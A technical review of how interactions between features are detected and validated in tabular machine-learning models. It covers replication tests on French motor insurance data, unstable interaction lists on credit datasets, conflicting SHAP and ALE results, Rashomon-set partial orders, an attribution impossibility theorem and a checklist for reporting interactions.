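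Two tables can also have the same strength and a ratio of zero. Suppose three regions are equally common, half the cars are new, and older cars have the opposite residuals to these:

| New cars | Region 1 | Region 2 | Region 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery model | +0.30 | −0.30 | 0 |
| Confirmation model | +0.17 | +0.17 | −0.34 |

Each table has a root-mean-square strength of about 0.24, so the interaction energy for vehicle age and region would be about the same in both models. But the products in the three columns are +0.051, −0.051 and 0, which add up to zero, so the interaction takes a different form in each model.

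Two tables with very small values can also match, so a high ratio alone is not enough to keep a pair. Gao and Sun show how an algorithm can produce such a match. In their example, the true log rate is ax₁ + bx₂, where each feature is −1 or 1. A tree with three leaves that splits on x₂ only when x₁ = 1 introduces an interaction of (b/2)x₁x₂. If the algorithm builds this tree on every sample, the interaction replicates even though the data contain none.

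The test therefore also sets a floor. The reproduced strength, which is θ times the strength in the discovery model, must exceed all three of these values:

- a quarter of the pair's own strength in the discovery model
- a quarter of the typical strength across all pairs
- 2% of the spread of the predictions

The last value matters most when a model has learned no real interactions, because every pair is then weak and the other two values shrink too.

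With 36 pairs tested, some could pass by chance. The Benjamini–Yekutieli correction limits the expected share of false discoveries among the pairs that pass to 5%, even though all the tests use the same two models. If only one pair stands out, its p-value must be below about 0.0003 to pass.

The correction made no difference to the lists for the motor data. With 179,000 policies in the evaluation part, the standard errors are so small that changing the 5% level to 1% or 20% left the average list at 12 pairs. The length of the list depends mainly on the floor the analyst sets for how much of the pattern the confirmation model must reproduce. Raising that floor from a quarter to a half cut the average list to 6.4 pairs.

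The p-values are also calculated for two fixed models, so they do not measure how much θ would vary if the models were trained again. For bonus-malus × brand, θ ranged from 0.08 to 1.00 across Gao and Sun's five splits of the data.

### Which interactions replicated

The table gives the results for nine of the 36 pairs across those five splits:

| Pair | Average rank by energy | Average θ | Range of θ | Splits that keep it |
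|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle age × brand | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.78 to 1.06 | 5 |
| Driver age × bonus-malus | 2.2 | 0.62 | 0.43 to 0.89 | 5 |
| Driver age × region | 4.4 | 0.50 | 0.31 to 0.67 | 5 |
| Vehicle age × region | 4.6 | 0.10 | 0.03 to 0.21 | 0 |
| Bonus-malus × region | 5.4 | 0.20 | 0.00 to 0.44 | 1 |
| Bonus-malus × brand | 8.6 | 0.65 | 0.08 to 1.00 | 4 |
| Vehicle age × fuel | 11.4 | 0.96 | 0.47 to 1.45 | 5 |
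| Vehicle power × driver age | 19.6 | 0.80 | 0.54 to 1.35 | 5 |
| Brand × fuel | 20.0 | 0.99 | 0.59 to 1.59 | 5 |

An interaction's strength often doesn't match how well it replicates. Vehicle age × region is the fourth strongest pair on average, but the confirmation model never reproduces more than 21% of its pattern. Brand × fuel ranks about 20th but replicates almost fully. Bonus-malus × region, which improved the AIC when added to the formula, passes in only one split.

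Eleven pairs pass in at least four splits, including all eight that appear in the two lists of five compared earlier. Those lists therefore look like different selections from a longer set of interactions, so a pair's absence from one list is not evidence against that pair. However, all these studies used the same portfolio, so their agreement does not show that other insurers would find the same interactions.

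New cars explain much of the contrast between brand and region. In the first split, 64% of the energy of vehicle age × brand comes from one cell, new cars of brand B12. The discovery model gives this cell a residual of +0.85 on the log scale, or 2.3 times the claim rate that the main effects alone would give. The confirmation model gives it +0.70. In the raw data, new B12 cars have 0.45 claims per policy-year, compared with 0.08 for older B12 cars and between 0.10 and 0.19 for new cars of other brands.

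For vehicle age × region, the two models' corrections for new cars mostly differ. Region R21, where they agree, has only 0.4% of the policies. Brand B12 accounts for 64% of new cars, so both models are trained on many new B12 cars, whereas dividing new cars by region leaves small groups. The standard error of a log claim rate is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of claims. With 25 claims it is 0.2, so an estimated rate can easily be off by 20% by chance, and a flexible model may fit that error.

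Replication also helps select interactions that improve predictions. With only 20,000 policies per model, the boosted trees predicted worse than an additive model, which had a deviance of 0.3159. Adding the pairs that passed the test (6.6 on average) to the additive model lowered its deviance to 0.3132. Adding the same number of pairs chosen by energy lowered it to 0.3141, and adding all 36 pairs lowered it to 0.3143. With about 184,000 policies per model, adding the 12 pairs that passed gave 90% of the improvement from adding all 36.

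Near-duplicate rows in the data are a possible weakness. The lecture notes *Responsible Machine Learning with Insurance Applications* describe a group of 22 rows with identical risk factors, exposures and claim frequencies, and very similar policy numbers. When such rows fall on both sides of a random split, a model can score better by memorising them. In the notes, a boosted model explained 6.0% of the deviance with a random split, but 5.0% when related rows were kept together.

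Gao and Sun do not mention keeping these rows together. If they split them at random, the discovery and confirmation models shared some chance claims, which could inflate the replication ratios. The pairs that passed might therefore look more reliable than they are, but inflated ratios can't easily explain why vehicle age × region failed.

### New data and different models

The replication test trains the same algorithm on different data, while the searches across Rashomon sets compare different models on the same data. The two designs can lead to opposite conclusions about the same interaction.

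Ten networks trained on the same policies with different random seeds might learn similar regional corrections, because their training data contain the same new cars in each region and the same chance claims. The vehicle age × region interaction would then look stable across seeds, although it does not replicate on new policies. Richman and colleagues trained ten networks this way but report only how their losses varied, not their interactions.

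Vehicle age × brand replicates well between Gao and Sun's models, but it is absent from Havrylenko and Heger's boosted model and from every additive model. Replication shows that one algorithm learns the interaction again from new data, but other accurate models may still lack it.

Failing the test is not conclusive either, because each model is trained on only a third of the data that remains after the test set is removed. The average length of the list grew from 6.6 pairs with 20,000 policies per model to 9 with 50,000 and 12 with about 184,000, so more data might confirm some of the weaker pairs.

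An analyst could also train the confirmation model with a different algorithm. Gao and Sun have not tested this, but they expect it to remove some interactions that arise from correlated copies of features, along with true interactions that only one algorithm can represent.

### Unstable lists on credit data

Gao and Sun applied the same test to two credit datasets, HELOC (10,459 credit applications) and UCI credit (30,000 card holders). Each has 23 features, and so 253 feature pairs. On both datasets, boosted trees predicted no better than an additive model, so there was little sign of strong interactions.

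| | HELOC | UCI credit |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs kept per split, on average | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| Average Jaccard similarity between splits | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| Log loss of the additive model | 0.5508 | 0.4312 |
| Log loss after adding the kept pairs | 0.5508 | 0.4303 |

Jaccard similarity is the number of feature pairs that two lists share, divided by the number that appear on at least one list. Five splits allow ten comparisons between lists. On HELOC, only two feature pairs were kept twice, so at least eight of the ten comparisons had a similarity of zero. Two teams could use the same algorithm, detector and cutoff on different samples of these applicants and report entirely different interactions.

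On UCI credit, 16 different pairs made the list at least once, but only the pair of latest repayment status and latest bill amount made it in every split. That pair alone would give two lists of average length a similarity of about 0.11, half the observed value. The latest repayment status appears in 16 of the 26 selections, so it is safer to say that this feature takes part in interactions than to say which features it interacts with.

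The floor contributes to the instability, because many pairs have strengths close to it. Lowering the floor from 2% to 1% of the spread of the predictions lengthens the average HELOC list from 2 pairs to 10.4, and raising it to 3% shortens the list to 0.2 pairs. But with no floor, the lists grow to 23 pairs on HELOC and 35 on UCI credit, still change about as much between splits, and make the additive model's predictions worse.

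### Opposite directions on Lending Club loans

These credit experiments changed the training data and kept the detector the same. *Blog_interactions*, by vla6, instead applies several detectors to one model of loans from the American lender Lending Club. Two of them, SHAP and accumulated local effects (ALE), give opposite directions for the interaction between interest rate and loan term. Friedman's H-statistic, also included in the comparison, can't show which direction is right because it squares the interaction and so loses its sign.

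ALE divides the values of two features into small cells. For each cell, it takes only the loans in that cell, moves both features between the cell's edges, and averages the resulting difference of differences δ. It then sums these averages across cells and removes the main effects. SHAP interaction values, like the Shapley indices described earlier, also use contexts from far outside the cell.

vla6 explains the conflict by a rare combination of features. ALE picks up customers with several risk factors, for whom a longer term increases the risk further. These customers barely affect SHAP because it averages over so many combinations. SHAP mainly reflects the more common pattern, in which a high interest rate already captures most of the default risk.

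A small calculation shows when this explanation works. Suppose δ for a high rate and a long term is −0.02 for most borrowers and +0.30 for borrowers with several other risk factors. As a simple stand-in for SHAP, take the average over all borrowers, and for ALE take the average within the high-rate, long-term cells:

| Share of borrowers with several risk factors | Average δ |
|---|---|
| 3%, among all borrowers | −0.010 |
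| 10%, within the high-rate, long-term cells | +0.012 |

The average becomes positive when the share exceeds 6.25%. If these borrowers made up 3% of every cell, both averages would be negative, so their rarity alone would not cause the conflict in this example. They must also be concentrated in the cells where ALE measures the interaction. Such concentration is plausible for loans because lenders usually charge risky borrowers more, but vla6's summary gives no counts to confirm it. An analyst could test this explanation by counting these borrowers in each cell and calculating δ separately for them and for everyone else.

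## What can be claimed about a single model, and ways to report agreement

An insurance analyst who reports that vehicle age interacts with region could mean that the fitted model is non-additive in these features, that the same training procedure would learn the interaction again, or that actual insurance claims depend on the two features jointly. The first can be true when the second is false. On the French motor data, a second model trained in the same way reproduced almost none of this interaction.

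| Claim | What supports it | What can undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The fitted model contains the interaction | Predictions from that model | An unstated definition of strength |
| Training would produce it again | More models, trained on new data | Noise in the original training sample |
| The data-generating process contains it | Data in which the features vary separately, or an experiment | Correlated or unmeasured features, and good models that lack the interaction |

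### What four predictions can prove

An interaction in a fitted model can be shown without a detector. If the model is additive in two features, the difference of differences δ is zero whatever values the other features take. A single non-zero δ, computed from four predictions, therefore proves that the two features interact on the output scale used. In the five-feature function used earlier, four predictions with x₅ = 1 prove that x₃ and x₄ interact, even though their baseline Möbius coefficient is zero.

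Trained models contain weak interactions almost everywhere, so proving that an interaction exists is rarely enough. Auditors also need to know its size, which depends on the five definitional choices discussed earlier. Two auditors who make the same choices and compute the score exactly will get the same number, so stating the definition resolves detector disagreement about a fitted model.

Analysts should make these choices before seeing any scores. Ewald and colleagues describe a survey by Krishna and colleagues in which practitioners chose between explanation methods mostly for superficial reasons, such as the publication year or whether the output matched their intuition. An analyst who chooses that way among a dozen detectors can find support for many different rankings.

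### Is one model's interaction trustworthy?

Li and colleagues argue that interactions taken from a single model "may not be trustworthy", because an accurate model may fail to preserve the true interactions and because other models with about the same accuracy have different ones.

Both reasons count against drawing conclusions about the data-generating process from a single model. As the example of the correlated product showed, we cannot tell from accuracy which model has the right form. A model can also miss an interaction that exists in the process. Ewald and colleagues show that the best model under squared error can ignore a feature that affects only the spread of the outcome, because it predicts the average. Likewise, if two features interacted only in their effect on the spread of claims, the best model of average claims would show no interaction between them.

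The argument is weaker against the claim that retraining would reproduce the interaction, because training may almost never reach a good model without it, even if one exists. In the recidivism experiment, for example, retraining with new random seeds produced far narrower ranges than masking features did. Measuring how often an interaction comes back requires retraining the model.

Retraining is most informative when the analyst compares the interactions' patterns as well as their strengths. Gao and Sun tested this on data with three true interactions among 1,225 pairs. When they kept every pair that was strong enough in each of two models, on average about half of the kept pairs were false. Also requiring the second model to reproduce the first one's pattern cut this share to 1%. They prove that comparing two independently trained models cancels their random errors on average, but not the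 systematic errors they share, which is why interactions with noisy copies of features could pass the test in the earlier experiment.

Li and colleagues' argument does not apply to claims about the fitted model. If an insurer uses a model that sets higher prices for new cars in one region, customers with new cars there pay more, whatever prices other models would have set. An audit of a deployed model needs to establish only this kind of claim. The audit covers only the version examined, so a lender that retrains its model every month needs a new audit each time. Other models matter if the auditor also asks whether the lender could have avoided the interaction without losing accuracy, which one equally accurate model without the interaction is enough to show.

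### Ranges and partial orders

Someone who wants to make a claim about more than one model can report what all good models have in common. The simplest way is to give the range of the interaction's scores across the Rashomon set, which shows whether every good model in the search contains the interaction.

However, the score ranges of two feature pairs can overlap even when every model puts the pairs in the same order. Suppose pair A scores 1, 2 and 3 in three good models, and pair B scores 2, 3 and 4 in the same models. The ranges overlap, but B scores higher than A in all three.

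In *Partial Order in Chaos*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021) check such comparisons directly for single features. They first leave out any feature whose contribution is positive in some good models and negative in others. They then rank one feature above another only if that order holds in every model within the tolerance. This gives a partial order, in which some pairs of features are ranked and others are incomparable.

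Laberge and colleagues illustrate the problem with averaging using five neural networks trained on data where x₁ and x₂ play identical roles. For the input they examined, four networks ranked x₂ above x₁ and one ranked x₁ above x₂, so averaging the scores or the ranks puts x₂ first. But the network that ranked x₁ higher was the second most accurate of the five. Under Laberge and colleagues' rule, x₁ and x₂ are incomparable, which matches how the data were made. All five networks ranked both features above x₃.

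Requiring every model to agree ensures that a report ranking A above B and B above C also ranks A above C, though the requirement may seem too strict. With a 90% threshold, A could rank above B in 90% of models and B above C in 90%, but A above C in only 80%. The report would then include the first two rankings without the third. Laberge and colleagues also argue that a model that disagrees with the rest but is within the tolerance is still a good model. If it is less accurate than the others, a smaller tolerance will remove it.

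Their method works for additive regression, kernel ridge regression and random forests, but not for neural networks. For forests, they train 1,000 trees and consider every forest that uses at least m of them. The lowest score a feature can have in any such forest is the average of its m lowest scores from individual trees. This works because SHAP is linear, so a forest's score is the average of its trees' scores. The Shapley interaction index is also linear, so the same calculation could give ranges for pairs of features. It would not work for H² or interaction energy, which are not linear.

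On American census data, the researchers used forests of at least 798 trees to predict who earned more than $50,000. They accepted an error rate of up to 17%, about 3 percentage points above the best. The partial orders kept 54% of the statements that a single model would have supported. This is substantial agreement, but any two of these forests share at least 596 trees, so it is weaker evidence than agreement among independently trained models would be. Explaining the predictions for 2,000 people took about an hour.

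A consensus about interactions could be almost empty. In the recidivism experiment, the rule would leave out all 15 pairs because every pair's score changed sign among the good models. A scientist could take that as a useful warning, but an auditor would not learn from it what the deployed model does.

Another example from Laberge and colleagues shows why an auditor should not rely on consensus among models. They fitted models to COMPAS risk scores and compared two defendants: a 22-year-old Black man with no prior offences, whose score was 6, and a 54-year-old white man with three prior offences, whose score was 3. In the best-fitting model, race explained part of the gap. In other models within 2% of the lowest loss, race had the opposite effect, so the partial order left it out. Age mattered most in all the models.

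The researchers warn that these results do not establish how COMPAS works, because their models used seven features and COMPAS uses 137. Even if they had access to COMPAS itself, the absence of race from a partial order would not show that COMPAS ignores race.

### A theorem about feature rankings

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of correlated features can have all three of these properties:

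- **Faithful:** if a model scores one feature above another, the ranking does too.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model.
- **Complete:** the ranking puts every pair of features in order.

The theorem assumes that for any two features j and k in a correlated group, one model scores j higher and another scores k higher. A complete ranking must put one of them first, say j. If the ranking is also stable, it puts j first for every model, including the one that scores k higher, so it is not faithful to that model. Caraker and colleagues have checked the proof in Lean, a proof-checking language.

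The result depends mostly on the assumption, which correlation alone does not guarantee. If the outcome depends strongly on x₁ alone and x₂ has a correlation of only 0.1 with it, nearly all accurate models will rank x₁ first. The assumption holds when the two features are interchangeable, meaning that swapping them leaves the distribution of the data unchanged. Swapping them inside a model that scores them differently then produces an equally accurate model with the opposite ranking. Caraker and colleagues' claim that ranking such a pair is a coin flip also depends on the features being interchangeable. They also surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable rankings in 68%.

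The theorem is about single features, but its proof would work for any items that models can score, including pairs of features. The theorem then applies to interactions whenever two models in the class rank two pairs in opposite orders.

Two equally accurate models can contain different interactions. Suppose the outcome is ½(x₁ + x₂)x₃ plus noise with a variance of 1. All three features are standard normal, x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.9, and x₃ is independent of both. The models 0.95·x₁x₃ and 0.95·x₂x₃ each have a mean squared error of 1.0475, which is within 5% of the lowest possible error. The first model has an interaction only between x₁ and x₃, and the second only between x₂ and x₃, so no complete ranking of these two pairs can be faithful to both models.

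The paper's numerical results do not carry over as easily. For example, it uses the number of times boosted trees split on each of two correlated features to derive how unequal the two features' scores are. That calculation does not cover scores for pairs of features. Some of the paper's other assumptions hold only if the model is approximately additive, as Caraker and colleagues acknowledge, so they are least reliable when interactions are strong.

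An analyst can avoid the contradiction by giving up one of the properties. Ranking the interactions in a single model gives up stability, which is acceptable if the claim is only about that model. A partial order gives up completeness.

### Averages over retrained models

Caraker and colleagues also give up completeness, but by averaging across models. They train many models with different seeds, average the absolute SHAP values of each feature, and report a tie when the difference between two features' averages is small compared with its standard error. They recommend at least 25 models, which they say brings the rate of reversed rankings below 1%.

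The number of models needed to separate two features depends on how far apart their scores are. The paper's formula is 2.71σ²/Δ², where Δ is the average difference between the two scores and σ is the standard deviation of that difference across models. If Δ is a third of σ, the formula gives 25 models. If the features are interchangeable, Δ is zero and no number of models can separate them.

An average interaction score may not describe any actual model. In the example above, each pair has an interaction energy of 0.90 in one model and 0 in the other, so the average is 0.45 for both pairs. Averaging the two models' predictions gives a third model, 0.475(x₁ + x₂)x₃, in which each pair has an energy of only 0.23. If the score were linear, the average would match this combined model's score. The method of Caraker and colleagues also lacks this property, because it averages absolute values.

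Averages still describe what a training procedure tends to produce, but a lender that deploys one of the 25 models can't use the average to explain that model's decisions.

### Regions where detectors agree

Another approach is to keep the model fixed and try to reduce disagreement between methods. *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2024) compares three measures of feature importance: partial dependence, SHAP and permutation importance. These correspond to the pure, partial and full effects described earlier, which differ only in how they count interactions, so they agree if the model is additive.

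Their example has features that are uniform between −1 and 1. The model returns x₀ when x₁ is at least 0, and x₂ otherwise. Using their definitions, we can calculate the importance of each feature exactly:

| Feature | Partial dependence | SHAP | Permutation | All three, x₁ ≥ 0 | All three, x₁ < 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₀ | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0 |
| x₁ | 0 | 0.042 | 0.167 | 0 | 0 |
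| x₂ | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.167 | 0 | 0.333 |

Over the whole dataset, x₁ has no importance by partial dependence but ties for most important by permutation. When the data are split at x₁ = 0, the methods agree completely within each region. Laberge and colleagues find such splits automatically with a decision tree that divides the data into regions where the model is as close to additive as possible. The tree is part of the explanation, because without it a reader would see that x₁ has zero importance in both regions and miss that x₁ decides which other feature the model uses.

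*GRANITE*, published in January 2026, extends the idea to scores for pairs. It can leave two-feature interactions in place and split the data only to remove interactions among three or more features. In the earlier function 0.4·x₁x₂ + x₃x₄x₅ + 2·x₃, the Möbius coefficient and the Shapley indices disagreed about which pair was stronger, but a split on x₅ is enough to make them agree. Where x₅ = 1, they all give 0.4 to the pair x₁, x₂ and 1 to the pair x₃, x₄. Where x₅ = 0, they give 0.4 and 0.

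Some disagreements remain after the split. Where x₅ = 1, interaction energy ranks the pair x₃ and x₄ first, but H² still ranks the pair x₁ and x₂ first because it divides by the main effects.

The same paper measures how much disagreement remains on a dataset of hourly bicycle rentals. The table shows averages for a boosted-tree model, as a percentage of the disagreement without any splits:

| Comparison | Up to 2 regions | Up to 4 regions | Up to 8 regions |
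|---|---|---|---|
| Full against pure effects, by feature | 30% | 12% | 4% |
| Conditional against marginal distribution, by feature | 36% | 16% | 11% |

The method works best when effects change abruptly. For a smooth interaction such as x₁x₂, with both features uniform between −1 and 1, splitting one feature at its midpoint leaves a quarter of the interaction energy in each region. If a model contains three such products, each with its own pair of features, eight regions still leave a quarter of the total. Memory use is another limitation, because the number of stored predictions grows with the square of the number of rows. With 1,000 rows and ten features, the method stores about 10 million predictions.

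Methods can also agree because they share assumptions. Partial dependence, SHAP and permutation importance, as Laberge and colleagues define them, all ignore correlation when they fill in absent features, so their agreement is not evidence that a conditional score would match. Interaction energy and H² use the same averaged surface, so both miss any interaction that averages out. Agreement between two detectors is stronger evidence when they fill in absent features differently and treat larger terms differently.

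Regional explanations describe one model, and an equally accurate model might need different regions.

### What to state when reporting an interaction

Readers can interpret an interaction score only if the report states the following:

- **Detector:** the formula and any settings that affect it, such as the order of a Shapley index.
- **Output scale:** for example, claims or log claims, probability or log-odds.
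- **Baseline or background data:** the reference input, or the rows that supply values for the other features.
- **Model class:** the kind of model and the training algorithm, plus the tolerance if the claim covers a set of good models.
- **Result of retraining:** how many models the analyst trained, whether the data, the seed or the algorithm changed, and how much of the original pattern came back.

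Retraining doesn't have to take long. Gao and Sun needed only two models and about four minutes to test all 1,225 pairs of 50 features. They estimate that a test that ranks the original score among scores from refitted models would need about 63,000 refits, or five days on the same hardware, to keep three pairs.

Their results for the first split of the motor data fit into a short report:

| | Vehicle age × brand | Vehicle age × region |
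|---|---|---|
| Detector | Square root of interaction energy | Square root of interaction energy |
| Output scale | Log claim rate | Log claim rate |
| Background data | Policies used to train the first model | Policies used to train the first model |
| Model class | Boosted trees (XGBoost) | Boosted trees (XGBoost) |
| Strength in the first model | 0.151 | 0.060 |
| Strength reproduced by a second model, trained on other policies | 0.118 | 0.002 |

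The region column supports a conclusion about the first model only. The brand column also supports the conclusion that boosted trees would learn the interaction again from similar policies. Neither column shows that age and brand jointly affect real claims. An analyst could investigate that by checking whether new cars of brand B12 also have unusually high claim rates at other insurers, and whether an unrecorded feature, such as how the cars are used, explains the high rates.
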